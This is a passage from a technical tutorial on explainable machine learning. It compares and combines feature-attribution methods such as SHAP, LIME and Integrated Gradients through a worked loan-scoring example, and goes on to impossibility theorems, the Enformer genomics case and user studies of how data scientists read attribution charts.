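| KernelSHAP with two seeds | Random sampling | There are enough samples |
| Gradient times input and simple LRP, on a suitable ReLU network | Only the calculation steps | The software is consistent |
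| One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values | Treatment of joint effects | Joint effects matter little for this prediction |
| Integrated Gradients with two baselines | The comparison | The ranking does not depend on that choice of baseline |
| Interventional and conditional Shapley values | Treatment of correlated features | Correlations matter little for this prediction |

The third pair is the most useful for the loan model because it reveals the joint effect, but a lender worried about proxies for race would learn more from the last pair. Agreement does not replace a test on the model in either case, because it only shows that the scores stay about the same when one assumption changes.

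### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to merge attributions is to average them. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) first scales each attribution so that its scores sum to 1. The loan lists become (0.40, 0.33, 0.27) and (0.26, 0.39, 0.35), and their average is about (0.33, 0.36, 0.31). This ranks debt first, missed payments second and short history third, an order that neither method produced.

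Without scaling, the average scores are (3, 3.5, 3), so missed payments and short history tie. Scaling breaks the tie because gradient times input has the larger total, so each of its points counts for less. The averaged scores also no longer mean what the original scores did. The score of 0.36 for debt is neither the drop in risk from clearing the debt nor debt's share of the 7.5 points.

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging with a short derivation. Suppose there is a true explanation t. Let eⱼ be the scores from method j, and let ē be the average over methods. Each method's error has two parts:

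eⱼ − t = (eⱼ − ē) + (ē − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods gives

mean of ‖eⱼ − t‖² = mean of ‖eⱼ − ē‖² + ‖ē − t‖²

The cross term disappears because the deviations eⱼ − ē sum to zero. Rearranging shows that the squared error of the average attribution equals the methods' mean squared error minus their spread. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average attribution is never larger than the methods' mean squared error.

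The average of several attributions can easily be worse than the best method. Suppose the lender wants to split the score into parts and takes the Shapley values as the truth. The squared error is then 0 for Shapley values and 0² + 2² + 2² = 8 for gradient times input, with a mean of 4. Each list is at a squared distance of 2 from the average, (3, 3.5, 3), so the average has a squared error of 4 − 2 = 2. This is lower than the expected error of a random choice between the two methods, but higher than the error of the Shapley values alone.

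The derivation also assumes that there is one true explanation. If an applicant wants advice and a bank wants a breakdown, there are two true explanations, and the average matches neither. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the methods share. If two methods both give (3, 0, 4), their results have no spread, so the average has the same error as each of them.

Rieger and Hansen's experiments supported averaging more than these objections might suggest. They used a form of deletion test on five image classifiers, removing segments of each picture in order of their attribution scores. The plain average beat every single method on four of the networks and tied with Guided Backprop on the fifth. A second version divides each averaged score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so that features whose scores vary more between methods count for less. It beat the best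 single method on all five networks by between 0.1 and 3.4 points, with test scores ranging from about 67 to 87.

The best single method changed from one network to another, so averaging is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which method to trust. However, a deletion test may overstate the quality of an average. In the loan example, the averaged order ranked first of six on deletion but fifth on insertion, behind both original methods. It would be useful to check the image results with an insertion test too.

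Dividing by the standard deviation also requires choosing a constant to add to it. In the loan example, a small constant moves missed payments to last place, because the two methods disagree about them most. A constant above about 0.34 returns them to second. Rieger and Hansen set the constant to ten times the average standard deviation in the dataset. Applied to this one applicant, their rule gives about 0.46, which narrowly keeps missed payments in second place.

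Another reason to merge attributions is security. An attacker can imperceptibly alter an image so that the model's output stays the same but the explanation changes, for instance to hide a bias. Rieger and Hansen report that averaged explanations are much more robust to such attacks, apparently because an attack on one method transfers poorly to others. Averaging protects against these attacks only if the attacker cannot easily fool the combined methods at the same time, but it does not require that there be a single true explanation.

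### A credit model with 17 inputs

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that averages SHAP and LIME scores, then examined whether the averaging made sense. Their model predicts default from 17 input columns and combines five other models. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Their rankings of the eight shared features had a Kendall correlation (a measure of how well two rankings agree) of 0.43, which was not statistically significant. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

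Even the eight shared features are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because two random sets of ten drawn from 17 columns would share about six on average, and eight or more about one time in 20. The SHAP ranking came from 100 applicants and the LIME ranking from 50, which may explain some of the disagreement about order.

Pratama and Tseng conclude that when methods agree on the set of features but not on their order, an average of the scores is an artefact of the normalisation. They prefer to list the features that both methods select, or those that either selects, with equal weight. This is more honest because it doesn't invent an order, but it can discard a lot. In the loan example, debt is the only feature in both top-two lists, while the combined list contains all three.

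### Merging ranks and handling signs

Ranks avoid the problem of incompatible units. In the loan example, the average ranks are 1.5 for debt, 2 for missed payments and 2.5 for short history, so the order is the same as before. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, merge the rankings from Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline. They leave out LIME, SHAP and gradient times input because those methods are unstable. This is a sensible way to get a stable ensemble, but the three remaining methods are closely related. Koenen and Wright report that Integrated Gradients and one version of DeepLIFT behave very similarly in practice, so the three methods may not give three independent rankings.

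Ranking by size also hides conflicts of sign. Suppose two methods both rank bankruptcy first, but one attributes a higher risk to it and the other a lower risk. Its average rank is 1, which looks like agreement. A rank-based ensemble therefore needs a penalty for conflicting signs, such as moving the feature down the list. Averaging signed scores penalises conflicts automatically, since +0.5 and −0.5 cancel to 0, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) counts this as an advantage. But a disputed feature then gets the same zero as an irrelevant one, so it is better to mark the conflict as well as penalise it.

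*Beyond single-model XAI* also merges explanations across different models (a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network). The merged explanation could show which features are useful under several modelling approaches, but it cannot explain why any one model made its prediction, which an auditor of a deployed model needs to know.

Other schemes give more weight to methods that agree with the rest. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, do this in four steps:

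1. Convert each method's scores for each case into ranks.
2. For each pair of methods, find the cases whose rankings are most similar to the current one under the first method, and check whether they are also similar under the second.
3. Average these pairwise results to give each method a confidence weight.
4. Average the ranks using those weights.

The second step uses more information than a comparison of top features. If two methods treat the same applicants as alike, they may be tracking the same pattern even if they rank the features differently. With only two methods, however, both get the same weight, so the result is the plain average rank.

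Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on eight datasets, using the merged ranks to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor. When they merged explanations of single predictions, AGREE matched or beat average ranks on seven datasets. When they merged explanations of the whole model, it did no better than average ranks. The test is indirect, because giving more weight to features that help predict the label can improve the predictor whether or not the original model used those features.

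A bigger problem is that weighting by agreement gives extra weight to methods that duplicate each other. A simpler version of AGREE sets confidence by how much the methods' top features overlap. If we compare the top two features of the five methods in the first section's table, each of the three methods that give (3, 2.5, 2) has an average overlap of 0.75 with the other four, while the other two have 0.625. The three methods gain weight because there are more of them. *WISCA* (2025) similarly reduces the influence of scores that lie far from the others. This is useful if the distant score is an error. But in the COMPAS study, gradient times input was the method that gave weight only to age and race, and an auditor would want to check that warning before an algorithm reduced its influence.

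### Choosing the weights by a test

In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues choose the weights for combining attributions that score best on a given measure of quality. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The method minimises infidelity for faithfulness and average sensitivity for stability. Both are quadratic problems that standard software can solve quickly.

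The loan example is small enough to solve by hand with the original scores. Give gradient times input a weight of w and Shapley values a weight of 1 − w. The merged list is (3, 2.5 + 2w, 2 + 2w). Over all seven groups of features that a tester could remove, the infidelity is

[16(1 − w)² + 32w²] / 7

At w = 0 and w = 1, this gives the earlier figures for Shapley values (2.29) and gradient times input (4.57). The minimum is 1.52 at w = 1/3, where the merged list is about (3, 3.17, 2.67), so the mixture predicts the effects of removing features better than either method alone. But if the tester removes only one feature at a time, gradient times input has no error and the best weight is w = 1. The best weight therefore depends on the test, so the lender has to choose a test instead of a method.

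Decker and colleagues prove a weighted version of the result about averages, in which the merged explanation's error equals the weighted mean error minus the weighted spread. Unlike a plain average, the optimal mixture cannot be worse than the best single method on the chosen measure, because it can give that method all the weight. Practitioners estimate the weights from a sample of test inputs, and the likely shortfall from the optimal mixture shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

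Their stability results for gradient-based methods on five image networks illustrate the difference. The figures are average sensitivities, so lower is better.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Weights chosen for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
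| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |

The plain average beat the best single method on only one network, while the optimised weights did on all five. But the best single method on the first three networks was Guided Backprop, whose attributions hardly changed in the original randomisation test. A method that depends little on the model can be very stable, and choosing weights only for stability will favour it. Developers who use this approach should first exclude methods that fail a randomisation test, and include faithfulness in the objective.

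The weights also differ from one prediction to the next. Two similar applicants could get different reasons partly because the program mixed the methods differently for each of them. A lender that has to treat applicants consistently would probably do better to use one set of weights for everyone, even if that somewhat lowers measured quality.

### Showing the disagreement

Instead of merging explanations, practitioners can compare them side by side. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that does this for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It shows TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for trees), KernelSHAP and LIME as heatmaps. Each row is a feature, each column is a range of its values, and the colour gives the average score of the cases in that range. Squares on top show how many of the forest's if-then rules for the selected class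 involve that range. Users look for agreements and conflicts, and judge them against what they know about the subject.

On the German Credit data, all three attribution methods and the rules linked savings below 100 marks with bad credit. For "other installment plans", the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules contradicted them. For age, TreeSHAP and LIME gave positive scores to the youngest applicants and negative scores to several older groups, while KernelSHAP gave near-neutral scores to everyone but the youngest. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution in both cases. Averaging would have hidden the disagreement over installment plans or turned the difference over age into a moderate score.

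The display doesn't show why the methods' results conflict, and some conflicts may reveal little about the model. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so a difference between them probably comes from sampling or from how they treat absent features. The rule counts are also hard to compare with attributions because, as Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out, a rule deep in a tree adds to the count even if it affects very few cases. The heatmaps average over many people, so they may hide differences between the methods' results for individual applicants.

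Three specialists tried the interface on weather data, and all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The weather specialist, who had less experience with explanation methods, found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions. The evaluation had only three participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the display improves decisions, but it suggests that side-by-side views suit analysts better than the general public.

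### When to merge and when to show

Merging is easiest to defend when the lists all estimate the same quantity. Ten KernelSHAP runs that differ only in their random seeds estimate the same Shapley values, so their average is a better estimate. Averaging over baselines can also be meaningful. The applicant's Shapley values are (3, 2.5, 2) against a person with zeros throughout and (3, 0, 4) against a person who also has debt. The average, (3, 1.25, 3), is exactly the applicant's Shapley values against a group split evenly between these two kinds of people. DeepSHAP and expected gradients use this principle by averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

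Averaging across different methods is harder to justify, but it can be acceptable for screening. An engineer who wants a shortlist of features to test can merge the rankings or take every feature that any method ranks highly. A bad entry then leads to one unnecessary test. The engineer should not quote the merged scores as contributions, because they no longer measure any specific quantity.

The lists should stay separate if they answer different questions, if their signs conflict, or if a decision depends on the order. For example, the lender's analysts should see both (3, 2.5, 2) and (3, 4.5, 4), with a note on what each measures. The applicant needs only the second. Experts disagree about whether to run several methods routinely, but a clear question is often enough to determine which list to use.

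Practitioners who combine different methods have created a new attribution method and should test it like any other, with a randomisation test, a comparison with random rankings and at least one faithfulness measure not used to choose the weights. They should report the results beside those of the best single method, because on squared-error measures a combination is mathematically guaranteed to beat the component methods' average score.

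## Adding evidence of other kinds

People often want to know something that an attribution does not measure, such as what would reverse a decision or whether a pattern holds outside the model. Other kinds of evidence answer those questions more directly and should sometimes override the attribution scores.

### What would reverse the decision

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk score of 4 or more. The applicant scores 7.5. Setting missed payments to zero lowers the score to 4.5, so the lender still refuses. Setting debt to zero gives 3 and setting short history to zero gives 3.5, so either change leads to approval. Missed payments have the largest Shapley value, yet they are the only feature whose removal does not change the decision.

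The applicant cannot tell from the Shapley values (3, 2.5, 2) whether a single change would help. The linear model 3a + 2.5b + 2c has the same Shapley values, but removing any one feature from it leaves an output of at least 4.5, so no single change would help. The applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, the lender has to run the model on altered inputs.

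Cutting debt from 1 to 0.2 is enough for approval, with a score of 3.9. The smallest change that gets approval, measured by straight-line distance, is to cut missed payments to 0.65, debt to 0.6 and short history to 0.72, which gives 3.98. But nobody can undo a missed payment, and a credit history only lengthens with time, so this change may be useless as advice. Whoever sets up the search has to decide which changes are possible and how hard each one is.

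*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* distinguishes counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be the nearest from ordinary ones. An applicant given a guaranteed nearest counterfactual also learns that every smaller change fails, which is informative even about a very complex model. Practical programs search by rules of thumb and don't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest. On a jagged model, the points all around an ordinary counterfactual might be refusals. Even in the smooth loan model, an applicant who cuts debt to 0.25 instead of 0.2 scores 4.125 and is refused, so the lender should test nearby points and leave a margin.

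Advice of this kind can't always be stable. Fokkema et al. (2023) proved that, in general, no single attribution method can both point towards a better decision and change only slightly when the input does. The result also covers counterfactuals. If a model refuses values between 4 and 6 and approves everything else, the advice should be to go down at 4.1 and up at 5.9, so somewhere in between it has to jump or vanish. One way round this is to give several options, and the loan applicant has two.

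### The impossibility theorem

The two loan models with identical Shapley values are a small case of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem has two conditions on the method:

- **Complete.** The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
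- **Linear.** When a model is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the input with almost any behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks easily meet this requirement.

The theorem treats an attribution as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature slightly will raise the output or that it will lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the first is true, and specificity is the chance when the second is true. A coin that comes up "raise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem gives

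sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case over the models in the class, which is no better than the coin.

A feature's score from a complete method doesn't determine whether increasing the feature will raise the model's output. Take two models with one feature each, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77. A rule that uses only the score must treat the two models the same way. If it predicts an increase with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in larger models, because adding the same function of other features to both f and g leaves the two scores for x equal.

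Bilodeau and colleagues name two exceptions. The first is a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere and so behaves the same way near the input and far from it. The second is a question about infinitesimal changes, which the slope at the input answers by definition. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Here it distinguishes the two models, because the slope is 1 for f and −2 for g.

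Querying the model avoids the problem because it measures the behaviour in question. Running the model once at 1.1 distinguishes f from g, and three runs show which single removal would get the loan approved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly. Broader claims take more runs. If 5% of the inputs in some region would reverse a decision, 59 random queries there have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible, since 17 features with ten levels each have 10¹⁷ combinations. Attributions can still help people choose which queries to run first.

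Later work partly supports the objection that real models are not worst cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A very deep tree can put any finite set of other predictions into tiny leaves that contain none of those inputs, so the SHAP values do not constrain those predictions. For the same reason, collecting more SHAP explanations doesn't help.

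This standard is strict because it concerns what a user can rule out with certainty. A developer who knows that a model is shallow or smooth can reasonably learn something from its attributions. A loan applicant usually doesn't know such things, so the lender would have to disclose those properties or, more simply, run the queries for the applicant.

### The model across many cases

An attribution for one applicant is poor evidence about applicants in general. A partial dependence plot gives a wider view. It sets one feature to the same value v for everyone, leaves the other features alone and averages the outputs:

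PD(v) = average over applicants i of f(aᵢ, v, cᵢ)

Suppose debt and short history both range evenly from 0 to 1 and are equal for every applicant. The partial dependence of the risk score on debt is then a straight line that rises by 2.5. The average includes people with heavy debt and a long history, although the data contain no such people.

An accumulated local effects plot avoids most such combinations. It divides debt into narrow bands and, using only the applicants in each band, measures how much the output changes on average when their debt moves from one edge of the band to the other. It then adds up these averages. In the loan data the curve also rises by 2.5 in total, but its slope climbs from 0.5 at the lowest debts to 4.5 at the highest. This correctly shows that extra debt affects the output most for applicants who already have a lot.

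Neither plot gives the right answer for one person. An applicant who clears a debt of 1 and still has a short history gains 4.5 points, not 2.5. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average, so if a feature raises risk for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the rest, its partial dependence is flat. Drawing one curve per applicant reveals both problems. Effect plots should override an attribution when someone has generalised from a single case, but for a question about one applicant, the result of querying the model directly should override the plots.

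Unlike attributions, permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. If the three loan features are independent, each is 1 for half the applicants, and the model's scores are perfectly accurate, shuffling debt raises the mean squared error by about 5.1, shuffling missed payments by 4.5, and shuffling short history by 4. Debt has the highest permutation importance, although missed payments have the largest Shapley value for the applicant. A feature with large attributions and no permutation importance is suspect, because it changes the model's predictions without making them more accurate.

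Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove a feature the model depends on. In its example, the data lie on a ring, and one feature clearly affects the model's output but has a SHAP value of zero at every data point. The values are zero because SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, and the outputs there cancel the feature's effect.

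Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a small average then justifies dropping the feature, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even when it estimates the true Shapley values poorly. The result complements the impossibility theorem by identifying a precise task at which an attribution method succeeds. A large average doesn't justify keeping the feature, however, because it may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur.

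### Errors and training records

A faithful attribution can explain a wrong prediction. Suppose the lender's model is right about 95% of 900 applicants with long credit histories and 65% of 100 applicants with short ones. Its overall accuracy is 92%, and a reviewer couldn't tell from an individual attribution that the model is less accurate for the second group. The lender has to compare error rates by subgroup, and should stop citing attribution scores as good reasons for refusal wherever the predictions are unreliable. These error rates may be incomplete, because lenders seldom learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

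To find out where a pattern came from, developers can look for influential training examples. The direct method is to remove some records, retrain the model and compare its predictions. Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining. Suppose that removing 40 loans from one bad year cuts the loan model's joint term from 4 to 0.25 and leaves the other terms unchanged. The applicant's score drops to 3.75, and the loan is approved. The original attribution still describes the original model correctly, but a refusal that depends on 40 unusual loans needs a better justification than a list of scores. The earlier experiment with mislabelled training images showed that attributions are weak at finding such faults.

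### Equally accurate models

Even when the data are sound, several models may fit them equally well. In the earlier dataset where debt and short history always occur together, these three formulas make identical predictions for every recorded applicant.

| Model | Shapley values (a, b, c) | Score after clearing debt |
|---|---|---|
| 3a + 4bc + 0.5b | (3, 2.5, 2) | 3 |
| 3a + 4.5b | (3, 4.5, 0) | 3 |
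| 3a + 4.5c | (3, 0, 4.5) | 7.5 |

Under the third model, paying off the debt brings an applicant no closer to a loan. Accuracy on the existing records cannot show which model is best, so the advice depends on which one the lender happened to train. In all three models, though, missed payments contribute 3 points, and debt and short history together contribute 4.5.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version for collinear features, which are nearly interchangeable in the data. No ranking from a single model can then be at once faithful to that model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over many models. For the three loan models, the average is about (3, 2.33, 2.17), which is more stable but doesn't describe any of them.

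The range of scores across models should take precedence over one model's scores when the claim is about what predicts default, but only the model that made the decision is relevant to a claim about why a particular applicant was refused.

### Enformer and the enhancers

In a well-documented case from genomics, researchers combined several attributions and then compared them with laboratory experiments. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) introduced Enformer, a neural network that takes about 197,000 letters of DNA as input and predicts how active a gene is in many kinds of cell. Stretches of DNA called enhancers can raise a gene's activity from tens of thousands of letters away. To see which enhancers Enformer used, the researchers computed gradient times input, the network's attention weights,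 and scores from in silico mutagenesis (changing the input sequence and measuring how the prediction changes).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, cite this as an example of using diverse methods, and call for experiments when the right answer is unknown. The methods differ in a useful way, since attention weights are the same for every cell type, whereas the other two scores concern one chosen output. Cell-type-specific scores were better at finding enhancers, which suggests that the network uses different enhancers in different cells.

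The experimental evidence came from two earlier studies. They used CRISPRi, a technique for suppressing a chosen stretch of DNA in living cells, on more than 10,000 candidate enhancers and measured the effect on nearby genes. At almost every distance from the gene, Enformer's scores ranked the confirmed enhancers higher than random scores or an older network's scores did. Enformer's scores also did about as well as a leading method that needs laboratory measurements as input. This is far stronger evidence than agreement among the three scores would have been. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that, inside a language model, agreement among attribution methods did not track agreement with causal effects.

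A ranking can be correct even when the predicted effect sizes are far off. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, used the same CRISPRi data. Suppressing the median confirmed enhancer had changed a gene's activity by about 20%, but when they shuffled that enhancer's letters in Enformer's input, the predicted change was only about 4%. Enformer gets most of its accuracy from the DNA right beside the gene. With a window of just 1,001 letters, it explained about two-thirds as much variation as with the full input.

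Karollus and colleagues consider this compatible with the ranking result, since a weak effect can still rank first. But they consider the ranking result somewhat inflated, because the original test used absolute changes in predicted activity. Absolute changes favour highly active genes, and the experiments detect more enhancers for those genes.

The next check was whether Enformer could predict differences between people. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, gave it the DNA of 839 people and compared its predictions with gene activity in their brain tissue. Predicted and average measured activity had a correlation of 0.58 across genes, but the correlation across people for a single gene averaged 0.01. Predictions correlated significantly with measurements for 598 genes, but for 195 of these, about a third, the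 correlation was negative, so the predicted differences were in the wrong direction. A simpler linear method got the direction right for every gene it predicted significantly. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* reports similar errors of direction for Enformer and three other models in 421 people.

Enformer's predictions for the gene DDX11 had a correlation of 0.85 with the measurements, and in silico mutagenesis picked out the same DNA variant that an independent statistical analysis had identified as the cause. If DDX11 had been the only example shown, readers would have wrongly concluded that Enformer had learned how variants work.

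Attributions then helped to diagnose the failure. Sasse and colleagues first confirmed that the sum of the variants' scores was close to Enformer's prediction for 95% of the genes they examined. In 85% of genes, five or fewer variants drove the predicted differences between people. In the genes with backward predictions, Enformer predicted the opposite effect from the one in the human data for nearly all of these variants. The scores could show where the model was wrong about biology because they accurately reflected its predictions.

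*Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, a review, attributes the problem to the training data. These models are trained on differences between genes in a reference genome, not on differences between people's copies of the same gene. Training on personal genomes helps. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* reports that a retrained Enformer predicts differences between people about as well as linear models do, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two kinds of model. But they rely on different variants, and the retrained Enformer's most influential variants are more often ones that other evidence identifies as likely causes.

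### From a plausible story to a tested one

*Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that simulate cells, sets out four criteria for judging whether an explanation is more than plausible. Enformer has a mixed record on each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Enformer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention-consistent | Changing the proposed cause has the predicted direction of effect | Good at ranking enhancers, but often wrong about the direction of personal variants |
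| Context-specific | The explanation changes when the relevant cell state changes | Scores specific to a cell type found enhancers better |
| Counterfactually stable | Irrelevant changes leave the explanation much the same | Averaging over shifted inputs kept the direction of about 96% of significant correlations |
| Externally challengeable | Other kinds of measurement can contradict it | CRISPRi and personal genomes both did so in part |

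The third entry is indirect, because it concerns the stability of the predictions and not of the attributions themselves.

A story that fails the first criterion can still look convincing. Suppose default depends on everyday spending, but the lender records only total spending and holiday spending. The best model subtracts holiday spending from total spending. For someone who spends 5 in total and 2 on holidays, the attribution scores against a baseline of zeros are 5 and −2. These scores are faithful to the model, but a reader might wrongly conclude from them that spending on holidays makes people safer borrowers. If that person spends 1 more on holidays, both recorded figures rise by 1 and the predicted risk stays at 3.

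Attributions can still lead to a sound discovery if researchers then test them by experiment. Li and colleagues describe a study in which SHAP values from a model of protein data pointed to a protein, AKR1C3, as a possible cause of drug resistance. The researchers then used siRNA knockdown to reduce the protein in cells, and the result supported the idea. Li and colleagues stress that the SHAP values were a source of hypotheses and not evidence of mechanism. A single success is also little evidence of how often such suggestions are right. Measuring that would require testing all the top-ranked proteins along with some random ones.

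A lender could test whether debt causes default by offering debt relief to a random group of borrowers and comparing default rates. If relief made no difference, the lender should stop telling people that their debt makes them likely to default, even though clearing it would still lower their predicted risk.

### Matching the evidence to the question

| Question | Evidence to add | When it should override the scores |
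|---|---|---|
| What would reverse this decision? | A counterfactual, confirmed by running the model | Whenever someone will act on the answer |
| How does the model treat this feature in general? | Effect plots, with one curve per person | When the claim covers more than one case |
| Does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | Permutation importance | When large scores come with no loss of accuracy |
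| Can we drop this feature? | Average SHAP values on separately shuffled columns | When the usual average is small but this one is not |
| For whom is the model wrong? | Error rates by subgroup | When the prediction being explained is unreliable |
| Where did this pattern come from? | Influential training examples, confirmed by retraining | When a few odd records produce the decision |
| Would another good model give the same reasons? | Attributions across equally accurate models | When the claim is about the data and not one model |
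| Would changing this in the world change the outcome? | An experiment | Whenever the claim is about real causes |

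## Expert review and user studies

Moshkovitz and colleagues found in their survey that many practitioners check attributions against expert knowledge. Experts know things that testing the model can't reveal, such as that a hospital tag on an X-ray has nothing to do with bones. But their knowledge of the subject alone can't show whether an attribution describes the model correctly.

### What an expert can judge

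A credit officer who prefers the loan applicant's Shapley values, (3, 2.5, 2), to the gradient-times-input values, (3, 4.5, 4), is relying on experience with borrowers. Both lists are correct, so the preference is not evidence that one is more faithful to the model than the other.

An expert who looks at an attribution is judging two things at once, the model and the description of it.

| | Faithful attribution | Unfaithful attribution |
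|---|---|---|
| Model relies on sensible features | Expert approves, correctly | Expert may reject a good model |
| Model relies on an irrelevant feature | Expert finds the fault | Expert may approve a bad model |

Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on the day of the week on which people apply, but a faulty attribution credits missed payments instead. A loan officer would approve the attribution because missed payments are a plausible factor in a lending decision, and the fault would stay hidden. Expert approval is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is correct until someone has tested the attribution against the model.

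Objections are more useful because they can lead to a test. If the attribution lists the day of the week, the officer can say at once that it should not matter. The lender can then change the day and rerun the model. If the score changes, the officer has found a fault in the model, and if it doesn't, the attribution is probably wrong.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a widely used scheme that sorts evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises the scheme's three levels, which would look like this for the lender.

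| Level | What happens | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | A program scores the explanations, and no people take part | A deletion test |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers predict how the risk score changes |
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task | Credit officers decide real applications with and without attributions |

A common simplified task is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Volunteers asked to predict the applicant's score without the debt would probably subtract the debt's attribution from 7.5. They would get 3, the correct answer, with gradient times input and 5 with Shapley values. Gradient times input would do better on this task, but a credit officer never has to predict the model's output, because the model computes it.

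*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task. However, studies of real tasks are rare. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which about 20% of evaluations involved users and about 5% were application-grounded.

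### Data scientists who trusted the charts

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists notice faults. The researchers trained models on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its charts show the model directly.

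Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. But only four questioned the spike at 38, three noticed that two columns both recorded education, and one noticed duplicate job categories. On average they found fewer than three of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike and did not know what caused it, but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

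Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the tools' real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The models were the same for both groups, and only the explanations were wrong. Yet the false charts lowered people's confidence in the model and not in the explanations. They also made no significant difference to how often people voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly.

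Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the scores in the charts for single predictions, and 55% did not understand them at all. Participants who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs. Participants with more machine learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

The survey was harder than real work in one respect, because participants saw prepared output and could not query the model themselves. The models were also about 90% accurate on test data, so a high readiness rating had some basis. Results were more encouraging in a smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), where most of the ten practitioners used an explanation tool successfully despite struggling with background concepts. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials, but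 Kaur and colleagues had provided tutorials too, so a tutorial alone may not be enough.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these tests, partly because it depends on who is asked. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten experts to use KernelSHAP and two other methods in a program that requires no coding. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly (p = 0.08), while the experts complained about missing detail. No participant worked without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions.

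### Two experiments with fraud analysts

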